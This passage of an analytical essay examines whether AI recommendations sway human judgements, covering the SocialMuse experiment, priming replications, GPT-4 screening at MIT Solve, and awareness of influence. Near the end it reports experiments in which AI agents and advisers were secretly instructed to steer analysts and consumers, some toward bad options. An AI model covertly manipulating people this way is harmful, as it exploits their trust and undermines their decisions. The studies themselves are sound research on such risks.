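The groups were too small to rule out some effect on the experience also. Based on their means and standard deviations, the 95% interval for the difference between the gaps runs from about −0.5 to 0.8. Still, the result fits poorly with the four-step explanation, which starts with attention to the thing itself. In the SocialMuse experiment too, the recommendation could have led a participant who was hesitating between a 3 and a 4 to choose the 4 without making the idea seem any newer to her. This would still be automatic if she didn't intend it.

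Another part of the experiment counts against a purely automatic effect. Some viewers read that the recommender system was at an early stage of development and that its prediction was tentative, and for them the gap between high and low numbers was only 0.25, which was not statistically significant. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on how reliable people think the system is, and so is "not a purely numerical or priming-based effect". The data support this only weakly, because the gaps of 0.70 and 0.25 do not differ significantly from each other (p is about 0.19, calculated from the same means and standard deviations). A larger experiment could find that warnings about reliability have a large effect or almost none.

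The altered part of the prediction carried no information in any of the three experiments, but the participants didn't know that. The social security experiment is stronger evidence of automatic influence because people could see that the number was irrelevant. In an equivalent test for SocialMuse, researchers would tell participants that a lottery had picked the recommended peers. If the influence is fully automatic, participants' ratings of those peers' ideas should still rise.

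Even viewers who trusted the system had little reason to consult it about their own enjoyment. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared 551 guesses that members of the film site MovieLens made about films they had not yet seen with the ratings they gave later. The guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with the later ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions. Someone who has just finished watching a film presumably has an even greater advantage over the system, so moving their rating towards its prediction looks more like a bias than a sensible use of evidence. This argument doesn't apply to novelty ratings, because how new an idea is depends partly on what other people have thought of, and SocialMuse had access to far more people's ideas than any participant did.

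### Later evidence on displayed ratings

Recent work treats it as established that displayed predictions influence people's judgements. Chen and colleagues still cite the 2003 and 2013 experiments as evidence. They also describe a field experiment on MovieLens in which recommendations changed what members expected of films they hadn't seen, which in turn changed what they watched. This is weaker evidence of bias, because a recommendation can be a good reason to expect more from an unfamiliar film.

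In a follow-up to the 2013 work, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues moved real predictions up or down by one star to test whether displaying them differently could remove the pull. *Culling the Herd* reports a 24-week field experiment on purchases, in which 22,043 people rented films from a menu that displayed how many "likes" each film had. Raising the number of likes increased rentals whatever the quality of the film, but there was little evidence that the early boost led to herding. People were spending between $1.30 and $5.20 on each film, which may have made them more careful than someone paid a flat fee to give ratings on a five-point scale. A person can also rent a popular film without thinking any better of it afterwards.

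A person's earlier ratings can also influence later ones, even without a recommendation. *Anchoring Bias in Online Voting* (2012) found in data from two rating sites that people tend to give a high rating after a high one and a low rating after a low one, and that the effect fades as more ratings come in between. Nobody assigned the order of the items, so part of the pattern could come from people rating similar things in a row, though the analysis compared the data with randomised versions to guard against chance patterns. In the SocialMuse experiment, a recommendation that slightly raised the rating of a peer's first idea might also have raised the ratings of his next few.

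### The replication record of priming

Baten and colleagues call their effect priming, and priming has one of the worst replication records in psychology. In its most famous experiment, Bargh, Chen and Burrows (1996) exposed people to the stereotype of old age without their realising it, and reported that these people then walked more slowly as they left the laboratory. Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, repeated the experiment with more participants and automatic timing, and found no effect. They then ran it again, leading half of the experimenters to expect slow walking and the other half to expect the opposite. This time the participants walked more slowly, but only when the experimenter expected them to.

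There were earlier reasons to doubt the effect. According to Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), a post on a blog about replication in psychology, the first failed replication came within a few years of the original study. Researchers found an effect of only about a quarter of a standard deviation, which was not statistically significant, and took this as a sign that the effect depended on circumstances. By 2012 there were 15 tests in 8 articles. Together, they were compatible with a true effect of anywhere from −0.1 to 1.0 standard deviations in any given setting.

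Later evidence has been less favourable. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* reviewed 70 close replications of 49 findings. The effect was smaller than the original in 94% of them, and only 12 (17%) found a significant effect in the original direction. All 12 were among the 18 replications that involved an author of the original study, so none of the 52 by independent teams succeeded. Projects that run the same priming experiment in many laboratories at once have made more than a dozen attempts, almost all of them unsuccessful.

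Replication failures also affect priming studies that measure ratings rather than behaviour such as walking. In hostile priming, exposure to hostile material is said to make people rate another person as more hostile. The outcome in the SocialMuse experiment was also a rating. In *A Multi-Site Collaborative Study of the Hostile Priming Effect*, McCarthy, Gervais and colleagues (2021) give the original effect as about 3 points on a 0-to-10 scale and explain that a large replication had failed to match it.

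Defenders of priming point to meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. One from 2016 found an average effect of about 0.30 standard deviations, as Replication Index's *Experimental Social Psychology is Not a True Science* (2026) recounts, and another from 2023 also supported priming. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) objects that these analyses rely mostly on old studies whose plans were not published in advance. If journals mainly accepted studies that found an effect, the average of published results will be too high, however many studies it includes. The independent replications are a better guide, and nearly all of them failed to find the effect.

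A better defence of Baten and colleagues' result is that "priming" covers very different effects. Recognising "nurse" faster after reading "doctor" is also priming. *On the psychology of environmental preferences* explains this with a model in which activating one concept in memory makes linked concepts easier to access. Such effects arise within moments, in the same task as the cue, and researchers can measure them many times in each person. They have held up much better than the walking experiment, and so has anchoring. Accepting either requires assuming much less about the mind than accepting that a few words about old age can change how someone walks down a corridor.

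The SocialMuse result is closer to these more reliable effects. The recommendation was clearly visible while participants rated ideas, and it concerned the people whose ideas they were rating. The estimated effect was small and came from thousands of ratings, whereas the classic priming studies reported large effects from few participants. The experiment ran online, so no experimenter was present to influence participants, although they may still have guessed that the researchers expected them to favour the recommended peers.

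The SocialMuse effect doesn't fit word priming well, however. If the word "inspiration" had activated thoughts of originality, those thoughts would have been just as active when the participant rated the other four peers on the page. All six peers' ratings might then have risen, and comparing recommended with unrecommended peers would have missed most of the increase. The gap that Baten and colleagues found requires an influence specific to particular people, as a halo effect would be. Anchoring by a displayed prediction is also specific to particular items, which makes it the most similar well-tested effect. But the anchoring experiments gave people a number to move towards, while SocialMuse gave them only a name and a short phrase of praise.

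## The view that people treat a recommendation as information

A name and a short phrase of praise can still carry information. A participant in the SocialMuse experiment had seen only her own uses for a shoe and six peers' lists, but Baten and colleagues had trained the system on many other people's work. If she was unsure whether to rate the hamster bed a 3 or a 4, the recommendation was the only outside information she had, and it would have been odd to ignore it.

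She didn't need to know how SocialMuse worked to reason like this. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) takes from survey research the principle that people expect a system to be logical rather than random. It suggests, without testing the idea, that this expectation could cause errors, because someone who assumes a pattern may accept suggestions she should have corrected. But the expectation was correct for SocialMuse, which did not choose peers at random.

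### A rule for combining an impression with a signal

A simple rule describes how a person might combine what she thinks with what she has been told:

new judgement = own impression + weight × (what the signal implies − own impression).

A weight of 0 means she ignores the signal, and a weight of 1 means she replaces her own judgement with it. Suppose she judges the hamster bed to be a 3.2 and takes the recommendation to mean that this peer's ideas deserve about 3.7. With a weight of 0.084, her new judgement is 3.2 + 0.084 × 0.5 = 3.242, a rise of 0.042, the same as in the experiment.

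A weight of 0.084 takes very little trust. If her errors and the signal's errors are unrelated, the weight that keeps her average squared error lowest is

weight = (her typical error)² ÷ [(her typical error)² + (the signal's typical error)²].

If she is typically off by half a point, this weight is 0.084 when the signal is typically off by about 1.65 points, which is very inaccurate on a scale only four points long. Participants who thought SocialMuse was barely informative could therefore have produced the published result without any bias.

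The rule also weakens one argument for automatic bias, which is that a participant who trusted SocialMuse would have raised more than two or three of her ratings. If participants' impressions were spread evenly between the whole-number scores, raising every impression by 0.042 would increase about one in 24 ratings by a point. A participant's ratings would then look as if she had favoured a couple of ideas and ignored the recommendation for the others.

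Participants knew that SocialMuse picked two peers out of six each time, so not being picked was also evidence. A participant who reasoned carefully and raised her ratings of the two recommended peers should have lowered her ratings of the other four by half as much, leaving her average unchanged. The gap of 0.042 would then consist of a rise of 0.028 for the recommended peers and a fall of 0.014 for the others. A halo around the recommended peers gives no reason to expect the fall, although reduced attention to the other peers could also produce one.

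The worked example doesn't confirm the view, because a gap of a quarter of a point with a weight of 0.168 would fit just as well. Anchoring also fits the rule, since people in the experiment with jokes in effect gave a weight of about 0.35 to alterations that carried no information. The two views differ on what determines the weight. Someone reasoning from evidence gives more weight to a source she thinks is reliable and none to one she knows is random, whereas an automatic bias would still affect her judgement even if she knew the source was random.

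### What the two displayed reasons suggest

"Recommended for reducing idea redundancy" sounds like direct evidence of novelty, especially to participants who knew that non-redundant ideas counted towards their performance. "Recommended for better inspiration" is vaguer evidence. People are often inspired by ideas they hadn't thought of, but a common idea can also prompt a good one. If participants were drawing inferences from the recommendations, the message about redundancy should have raised their ratings more.

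Judging the ideas' novelty from the redundancy message would have been reasonable, but the message was misleading. It reflected who was following whom, so it could appear beside a peer with ordinary ideas whom few others followed. SocialMuse was also recommending someone to follow for the next object, so a participant who took the message as a comment on the shoe ideas in front of her was reading too much into it.

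### Ratings that change without a change of opinion

A participant could also raise her rating without finding the idea any newer or learning anything about it. She might do so because she had to justify in writing whom she followed. Suppose she has already decided to take SocialMuse's advice because it saves effort. "His ideas were the most novel" is a better explanation than "the system told me to", but it looks strange if she rated all his ideas 2, so she raises a couple of the ratings to 3.

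Baten and colleagues asked participants to explain their choices so that they would process the ideas more carefully. Expecting to defend a choice may have made some of them read a recommended peer's list more sceptically. But following a peer who wasn't recommended meant finding their own reasons, which is extra work. Such work affected people's judgements in a study by Beck and colleagues, in which 2,784 people checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to supply the right figure after flagging a wrong one.

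If participants were adjusting their ratings to fit their choices, the rise should be concentrated among recommended peers whom they went on to follow. The existing data can't settle this, because people also follow peers whose ideas they find novel. Testing it would require an experiment in which some participants rate ideas without choosing anyone to follow.

Participants may also have rated the ideas as they thought the researchers wanted, which psychologists call a demand effect. The researchers were paying them and had built the system that gave the advice on the screen. Participants lost nothing by giving a recommended peer an extra point, and doing so might have seemed polite. They might equally have resisted the recommendation, so demand could have lowered some ratings.

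Paying for accuracy ought to reduce a demand effect. Researchers can't pay people for accurate novelty ratings, because these have no correct answer, but they can pay for accurate guesses about how many people would name the same use. Studies of payment in other tasks have had mixed results. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave 3,132 people difficult questions on which the AI's advice was always wrong. When the researchers rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones, participants sought the advice less and followed it less. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, bonuses had no consistent effect. Even if payment clearly reduced the influence of recommendations, that wouldn't prove that people had been trying to please anyone, because money can also make them think harder.

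### A field experiment on screening innovations

If people treat recommendations as information, a recommendation with good reasons should influence them more than one without reasons, and should improve their decisions. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, tested this at MIT Solve, which runs yearly competitions for social ventures. They took 48 of the 531 submissions to a 2024 challenge on health equity and had 228 people decide which should go on to outside judges. Of the screeners, 72 were staff, reviewers or others connected with MIT Solve, and most of the rest were students.

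Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no AI advice, pass-or-fail recommendations from the language model GPT-4 on each of five criteria, or recommendations with a written rationale for each. A timer counted down two and a half minutes for each submission. Across 3,002 decisions, screeners agreed with GPT-4 54% of the time without advice, 73% when they saw its recommendations, and 75% when they also saw the rationales.

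The rationales seem to have added little until the decisions are split by what GPT-4 recommended. MIT Solve's screeners regarded three criteria as factual, such as whether the venture had a prototype. They regarded two as matters of judgement, including whether the submission was good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time. The share of submissions that screeners passed was as follows:

| GPT-4's recommendation | No advice | Recommendation only | With rationale |
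|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Reject on a factual criterion | 40.7% | 17.8% | 21.1% |
| Reject on a matter of judgement | 76.3% | 56.0% | 44.5% |

We can use the updating rule to compare these figures roughly if we count a recommendation to reject as implying a pass rate of zero. Screeners gave a rejection without a rationale a weight of about 0.56 on factual criteria (22.9 ÷ 40.7) and 0.27 on matters of judgement (20.3 ÷ 76.3). This looks like sensible use of evidence, since a language model is more likely to be right about whether a prototype exists than about whether a venture deserves attention. Adding a rationale raised the weight on matters of judgement to 0.42 but did not raise it on factual criteria. People connected with MIT Solve responded to the rejections much as the students did.

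The rise from 0.27 to 0.42 was reasonable only if the rationales contained good reasons to reject, and the later results suggest that many did not. In the conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), screeners did better with either kind of advice than with none, but no better with rationales than with recommendations alone. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes the same pattern in the newest version and adds that the rationales led screeners to reject more submissions that an expert panel would have let through. Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, said in the ESSEC Knowledge podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox* that when GPT-4 wrongly recommended rejecting a good submission, screeners overrode it about 80% of the time if they saw only the recommendation and 40% if they also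 saw a rationale.

These results support part of each view. Following the bare recommendations improved people's decisions, so it is hard to call this a bias. The rationales made people more compliant but no more accurate, so their influence came from something other than sound evidence, perhaps just fluent writing. The screeners weren't necessarily foolish to comply, since they couldn't easily check in two and a half minutes whether a rationale showed how GPT-4 had reached its decision. It was only plausible text.

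Novelty was not one of the five criteria. The nearest result comes from MIT Solve judges, who separately scored the 48 submissions for innovativeness. Without advice, the submissions that screeners passed scored 0.15 points higher than those they rejected. The difference was 0.37 with recommendations alone and 0.31 with rationales. Advice therefore seems to have helped screeners pick out more innovative ventures, although there were only 48 ventures and the gap between 0.37 and 0.31 could easily be chance. Because the scores came from the judges, they don't show whether GPT-4's advice made any venture seem newer to a screener. Lane and colleagues also warn that rationales may lead screeners to reject more unconventional submissions with high potential, but they describe the evidence as suggestive.

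### Tests that would separate bias from inference

The most direct test is to tell participants that a lottery picked the recommended peers. If ratings still rose, the cause could be an automatic bias, but participants could also be giving the ratings they think the researchers want. If ratings didn't rise, the result would be even harder to interpret. It would rule out a bias that operates whatever people believe, but participants might pay less attention to a lottery result than to a recommendation.

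Recommendations of known accuracy would reveal more. Researchers could tell participants how often the system, given two peers, picks the one whose ideas a separate panel found more novel. At 50% it does no better than a coin. They could then vary the figure between groups and fit

shift in ratings = a + b × (accuracy − 50%).

Here *a* is the shift that remains when the recommendation is worthless, and *b* is how strongly people respond to its quality. If ratings rose by 0.02 at 50% accuracy and by 0.06 at 90%, about a third of the larger shift would be bias. The result could easily be a mixture like this, and a yes-or-no test would miss it.

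However, participants may not simply accept a stated accuracy. Beck and colleagues measured people's attitudes to AI a week before the task and found that these predicted performance better than anything else they measured. Sceptical participants caught more errors. The researchers also tried to create a first impression by making the first three of ten suggestions either all correct or all wrong. A SocialMuse experiment could use a similar opening to let participants see the system's accuracy for themselves, as long as it also measured their prior trust in such systems.

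Baten and colleagues reported one average for both displayed reasons, but they could split the ratings by reason. If ratings rose more when the displayed reason was "reducing idea redundancy", that would favour inference. However, there are probably too few data to detect such a difference. If each reason accompanied half of the recommendations, the difference in the rise would have a standard error of roughly 0.021. It would need to be about 0.06, more than the whole published effect, to have an 80% chance of reaching significance. SocialMuse also gave the two reasons in different circumstances, so a new experiment would have to assign the wording at random.

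A better use of the existing ratings is to check which ideas gained. Under the updating rule, a recommendation should raise a rating more when the person's first impression of the idea is duller. If a recommendation implies a score of about 3.7 and has a weight of 0.084, an ordinary idea such as a doorstop that would have scored 2 should gain 0.14, while an idea that would have scored 4 should lose about 0.03. Closer attention would instead lower the first rating and raise the second, and a halo should raise both. The comparison with control participants' ratings that distinguishes attention from a halo would therefore also test for inference. This prediction assumes that people read a recommendation as a rough score. Someone who takes it only to mean "better than you think" would rate every idea a little higher.

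Researchers could also remove the recommendation and ask for a second rating a week later. If the participant had only been generous, or had been adjusting her ratings to match a choice, the increase in her rating should mostly disappear. If she had come to believe that few people would think of a hamster bed, it should last. She might remember her first rating and repeat it, so it would be better to have her rate new ideas from the same peer as well. A lasting increase still wouldn't show whether it came from inference or a halo effect, because a good opinion of a peer can outlast the recommendation whether or not that opinion was justified.

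### When reasonable updating still does harm

A person can weigh a signal sensibly and still end up worse off because the signal is wrong. The participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments could always decline to answer. Those with access to AI almost never did, and they answered correctly about a third as often as people without it, yet were nearly twice as confident. The researchers had chosen questions on which the AI would fail. Someone used to good answers from such a system had no particular reason to expect this, so at least some of the trust was reasonable. But participants followed the AI less when money was at stake, which suggests that some of the trust was careless.

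When many people see the same recommendation, averaging their ratings doesn't remove its error. Suppose 500 people rate the same idea, and each is typically out by one point, independently of the others. Their errors mostly cancel, so the average is typically out by only about 0.04. Now suppose they have all seen a recommendation that implies half a point too much, and each gives it a modest weight of 0.084. Each person has used the recommendation sensibly, but it raises the average by 0.042 because the same error is now in all 500 ratings. Adding more raters who have seen the recommendation won't reduce this error.

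Agreement between the raters would not reveal the problem. Beck and colleagues point out that studies often judge the quality of AI-assisted work by how well the people checking it agree, which can overstate that quality if the same suggestion influenced all of them. MIT Solve's usual process also uses agreement as a safeguard, since two screeners assess each submission independently and discuss it only if they disagree. Among submissions that GPT-4 would reject on a matter of judgement, a screener without advice fails about 24%, so two screeners would both fail about 6%, which would be rejected without discussion. That share would rise to about 19% if both screeners saw bare recommendations from GPT-4, and to about 31% if they also saw its rationales. These estimates treat the submissions as alike and the screeners as otherwise independent.

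## Whether people know they have been influenced

If a screener doesn't know that GPT-4's advice swayed her vote, she can't warn her colleagues not to treat it as an independent opinion, and neither she nor they can tell it from a vote she reached alone. Baten and colleagues suspected that their participants didn't know they had been influenced but didn't test this, so the evidence on awareness comes from other experiments. Depending on the experiment, people may have missed the cue, missed its effect on them, or misjudged the effect's size or direction.

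### Explaining a choice without knowing its cause

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argues that people often can't observe what causes their judgements. When asked why they chose something, they look for a plausible cause and report it, much as they would if they were explaining a stranger's choice. Their answer may be correct, but only because the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

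In one experiment, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The shares of shoppers choosing each pair, from left to right, were 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%, a pattern that would be unlikely (p is about 0.02) if position made no difference. Shoppers explained their choices by features of the stockings, such as the knit, and nobody gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have affected the choice, almost everyone denied it.

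This shows that people can be wrong about a cause, but not that they were relying on a theory. To test that, Nisbett and Wilson had women read about a job applicant, rate her, and say how much particular details, such as her looks, had affected their ratings. Other people, given only a description of the situation, guessed how much each detail would matter. The two sets of answers were very similar, and for most of the ratings neither matched the real effects, which the researchers knew because they had varied the details. If the raters had been able to observe the causes of their own judgements, their answers should have been more accurate than the other group's guesses.

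Nisbett and Wilson also ran an experiment on the halo effect, one of the better explanations of the SocialMuse result. Students watched an interview with a teacher who behaved warmly in one version and coldly in the other. Those who saw the cold version tended to find his appearance, mannerisms and accent irritating, although these were the same in both. They said these features had made them dislike him, when in fact their dislike had made the features irritating. A SocialMuse participant could make the same mistake by saying she thinks well of a peer because his ideas are novel, when she finds them novel partly because the system made her think well of him.

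### What a fair measure of awareness requires

Newell and Shanks (2014) reviewed decades of such findings in *Unconscious influences on decision making* and concluded that many claims of unconscious influence rest on poor measures of awareness. They explained the stocking result differently. Suppose a shopper looks at the pairs from left to right and switches her preference to each new pair unless it seems worse than the last. She will often end up with the rightmost pair, but she chooses by comparing pairs, and position matters only because it sets the order in which she looks. When she denies that position influenced her, she is describing her own reasoning correctly, and the researchers should have asked about her comparisons instead.

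This supports the shopper's denial better than her explanation, because she said the knit was better and it wasn't. But she may have thought she saw a difference, and if so, that imagined difference helped cause her choice.

Newell and Shanks proposed four criteria for a good measure of awareness:

- **Reliability.** Things that don't affect the behaviour shouldn't affect the report either. A measure fails if people recognise an influence but are too embarrassed to admit it.
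- **Relevance.** The question should be about the information that actually drives the behaviour, which is where the question about position may have failed.
- **Immediacy.** Researchers should ask during the behaviour or as soon as possible after it, before people forget.
- **Sensitivity.** The question should make it as easy as possible for people to report what they know, for example by showing them the same cues they had when they acted.

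The sensitivity of the questions made a large difference in research on a gambling game in which players draw cards from four decks, two of which lose money in the long run. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues reported in 1997 that players began to avoid the bad decks before they could say what was wrong with them. Maia and McClelland repeated the game in 2004 with much more detailed questions about each deck, and players who were choosing well could nearly always say which decks were better.

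A sensitive question can also make people seem aware of an influence they hadn't noticed. Asking "Did the recommendation raise your ratings?" suggests an explanation they may not have considered, and some will agree because it sounds plausible. The four criteria mainly guard against the opposite mistake, concluding that people are unaware when they aren't. Researchers therefore also need to check whether the people who report more influence were in fact influenced more.

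### Fifty analysts and an agent with an assigned preference

As Anthropic explains in *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), experts who use an AI agent usually assume that they still make the important decisions themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a randomised trial that tested this assumption in October 2026. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts spend about an hour with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code. The analysts estimated the benefits of an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended expanding the programme or ending it.

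The analysts had to make four decisions that had no single right answer. They could measure crop yield per hectare or yield relative to operating costs, and they could assess all the cooperative's farms or only those enrolled in the programme. They could count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produced more. They also had to choose between two statistical methods. For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

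The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% that chance would produce. Put another way, they chose an option about 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% when the agent favoured the alternative:

effect of the agent's preference = 86% − 14% = 72 percentage points.

If we ignore sampling error, at least 72% of the decisions would have been different if the coin had landed the other way. The true share could be higher, because some analysts may have rejected an option just because the agent favoured it, and each of them would have to be offset by one more analyst who followed the agent.

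Many analysts probably had no opinion for the agent to change. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article about the trial, reports that in 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a side. In 39%, the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. But when analysts had already taken a side and the agent argued against it, they switched 60% of the time.

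Afterwards, the analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Fifty-two percent rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. None guessed that anyone had assigned the agent's preferences. Those who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendations as the rest.

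The agent had less influence when it argued directly for a recommendation. A fifth coin flip decided whether it would argue for expanding the programme or ending it, and this shifted the analysts' recommendations by 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). However, the agent's preferences on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right for 61%, or about ten fewer of the 50 analysts. Herdagdelen and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory. It suggests that an analyst can remember choosing yield per hectare at the agent's suggestion and still not realise how far that choice and three others like it determined her conclusion.

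The trial gives much stronger evidence that the recommendations influenced people than that people didn't notice the influence. According to KIberblick, the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 analysts had started. Registering late gives less protection against choosing an analysis to suit early results, but such a choice could hardly have produced a gap of 72 points. The figures for what people said afterwards are less certain because the sample is so small. In a group of about 50, 15% is seven or eight people, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 7% to 27%. For the 52% who considered the recommendation more their own, the interval runs from about 38% to 66%, so we can't tell whether most such analysts would feel this way.

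The analysts knew the methods but not the subject, and nearly a third had two years' experience or less in this kind of work. They might have deferred less on a familiar topic. The agent also had instructions to take sides, but an agent without such instructions chose the same five options in 91% of test runs, so ordinary users may get one-sided advice too.

### Leaving the agent out of an explanation

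According to KIberblick's headline, experts follow the agent without noticing. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) concludes more cautiously that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. Even that goes slightly beyond the 15% figure, which comes from analysts' justifications of their choices, not from estimates of their reliance.

A justification gives reasons why a choice was right, which can be very different from how the person came to make it. Suppose an analyst measured yield per hectare because the agent recommended it, and she knows this. If asked to justify the choice, she might say that the cooperative has a fixed amount of land and needs to use it well. That is a better answer than "Claude suggested it", which wouldn't show whether the measure was suitable. Similarly, a doctor can defend a prescription without naming the lecturer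 who taught her about the drug.

She also had ordinary reasons to leave the agent out. Everyone involved knew she had been using it, so mentioning it might have seemed pointless. She may also have worried that admitting she took its advice would make her look less competent. Newell and Shanks would call the first a problem of relevance, since the question wasn't about influence, and the second a problem of reliability.

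The repeated arguments are stronger evidence, but not conclusive. There are a limited number of reasons to prefer yield per hectare, so an analyst working alone might have thought of the same ones, though she would be very unlikely to put them in the same words. If the agent's argument convinced her, it was her reason, and she reported it correctly. The rating of whose recommendation it was is also ambiguous. "More mine than the agent's" could mean that she thinks the agent had little effect, or that she has checked the work and takes responsibility for it.

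Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts "were persuaded or went along". An analyst who went along to save time probably knew it. One who was persuaded might truthfully say that she had heard a good argument, without realising that there was an equally good one for the other side and that the one she heard had been chosen at random. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might disagree with it.

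To find out whether the analysts knew the agent had influenced them, the researchers could have asked them about each decision, "Would you have chosen the same option if the agent had favoured the other one?" The correct answer is no for at least 72% of the decisions. If analysts said no for only 30%, they would be badly underestimating the agent's influence, but an answer of no for about 70% would mean that most of those who left the agent out of their justifications had known about its influence.

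### Misjudging how much an AI system matters

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2025) asked people about influence. In one experiment, people estimated what share of a cloud of moving dots was moving to the right. They worked with three algorithms: one accurate, one biased towards the right, and one noisy, with large errors that were not consistently in either direction. The accurate algorithm made people's estimates more accurate, and the biased one pushed their estimates to the right.

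Participants also rated how much each algorithm had influenced them. They said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the researchers measured about equal effects. They rated the biased algorithm's influence no higher than the noisy one's. So people noticed that the algorithms affected them but misjudged their relative influence. They may have reasoned that good advice is the kind they would follow, as Nisbett and Wilson would predict.

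This comparison depends on how large a rise in bias the researchers chose to treat as equal to a given rise in accuracy. Another choice could make the gap between perceived and actual influence larger or smaller. Judging moving dots is also a task with correct answers, so people can learn over many trials that an algorithm is wrong, but they get no such feedback when they rate novelty.

Amazon's AI summaries of product reviews are more like a recommendation on a website. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested how these summaries affect shoppers, using an experiment with 278 people. Participants imagined that a friend had asked them to buy something, such as a camera or a dog leash. They rated the product after reading its description, again after seeing either an AI summary or four user reviews, and once more after seeing the other source. The researchers had reworded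 each summary to make a positive and a negative version. They defined a source's influence as the change in rating, in the direction the source implied, just after the person saw it.

Participants then ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by how helpful they had been. They placed the summary above the reviews in only 15.6% of cases, but it had changed their ratings more than the reviews had in about 27% or 28%, nearly twice as often. They made the opposite mistake in about 5% of cases. (These percentages don't fit together perfectly, perhaps because of ties, so "nearly twice" is approximate.) Participants did have some awareness of the influence, since a source that had changed someone's ratings more also tended to rank higher, with a correlation of about 0.2 for both summaries and reviews.

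Wang and colleagues read this gap as a sign that people rely on AI summaries without realising it. But the researchers had asked about helpfulness, not influence. A person may know that a summary changed her mind and still think the reviews helped her more because they came from people who had used the product.

Measuring influence by the change in rating also favours whatever comes first. Suppose a glowing summary raises a shopper's rating of a camera from 3 to 4, and then four glowing reviews confirm it, so she stays at 4. The researchers would count one point of influence for the summary and none for the reviews. Yet she might have reached 4 from the reviews alone, and might trust that 4 only because of them. If she ranks the reviews as more helpful, her ranking may reflect what influenced her more accurately than the change in rating does. When the two sources agreed, the reviews did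 not change people's attitude to the product 43% of the time, so this could account for part of the gap.

A fairer test would compare each person's ranking only with what happened when the sources disagreed, because the second source could not then simply confirm the first. Asking each person which source had changed their rating more would also help. The analysis of the rankings was exploratory, but the ranking result may well hold after both changes, since people in other experiments also misjudge the size of such effects.

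### Advisers with a hidden aim

People can also recognise that an adviser has influenced them but misjudge whose interests it served. Sabour, Liu and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in PNAS in September 2026, and Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes the results. The 233 participants considered decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend, that each had one good option and three worse ones. They rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns with an AI adviser.

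One adviser was neutral. Another had secret instructions that gave it 100 points if the person ended up favouring a particular bad option, 50 for either of the other bad ones, and nothing for the good one. A third had the same aim and a set of known persuasion tactics. The advisers with a hidden aim made people about five to eight times as likely, in terms of odds, to prefer a bad option. The shift was as large as 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones. Most participants still called the adviser helpful:

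| Type of decision | Neutral adviser | Advisers with a hidden aim |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | 97.5% | 86.8% and 78.9% |
| Emotional | 87.2% | 86.5% and 75.6% |

If anything, calling an adviser helpful suggests that a person noticed its influence, because advice usually helps by changing what a person thinks or does. Most of these people seem instead to have missed that the adviser was working against them, though the evidence for this is mixed. Ratings of helpfulness were lower for the advisers with a hidden aim, though in one case by less than a point, and some participants wrote without prompting that the adviser might have an ulterior motive. The researchers did not ask everyone about motives, so we don't know how many had suspicions. The choices were also hypothetical, so participants had little reason to be on their guard.

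SocialMuse had no such aim, but a participant could also correctly report that a recommendation had raised her rating but be wrong about its purpose.

### Physicians who said the advice made them think

There is some evidence that people can notice an influence even when they don't simply follow the advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) had 228 critical care physicians choose treatments for difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Physicians saw one of three kinds of AI advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or a few options to avoid. Each physician also decided one case without advice.

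The recommendations were often poor. A physician who always followed the single recommendation would have chosen one of the best treatments, as judged by five experts, in 31.8% of cases. Physicians who saw the recommendation chose one of the best treatments in 56.3% of cases, compared with 47.1% for physicians without advice, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). The advice still affected physicians, who chose the recommended treatment in 26.8% of cases but would have chosen it in 8.0% without advice. When the advice was poor, they also seemed to move towards similar treatments, which were often better, for example by accepting its advice about fluids but changing the drug.

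In written comments at the end, seven physicians said that the AI had led them to think harder about a patient or reassess the case. Five of them had seen a single recommendation. One felt that "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". After each case, the physicians also chose from eight descriptions of how the AI had influenced them, and Sivaraman and colleagues say these answers fit the same theme.

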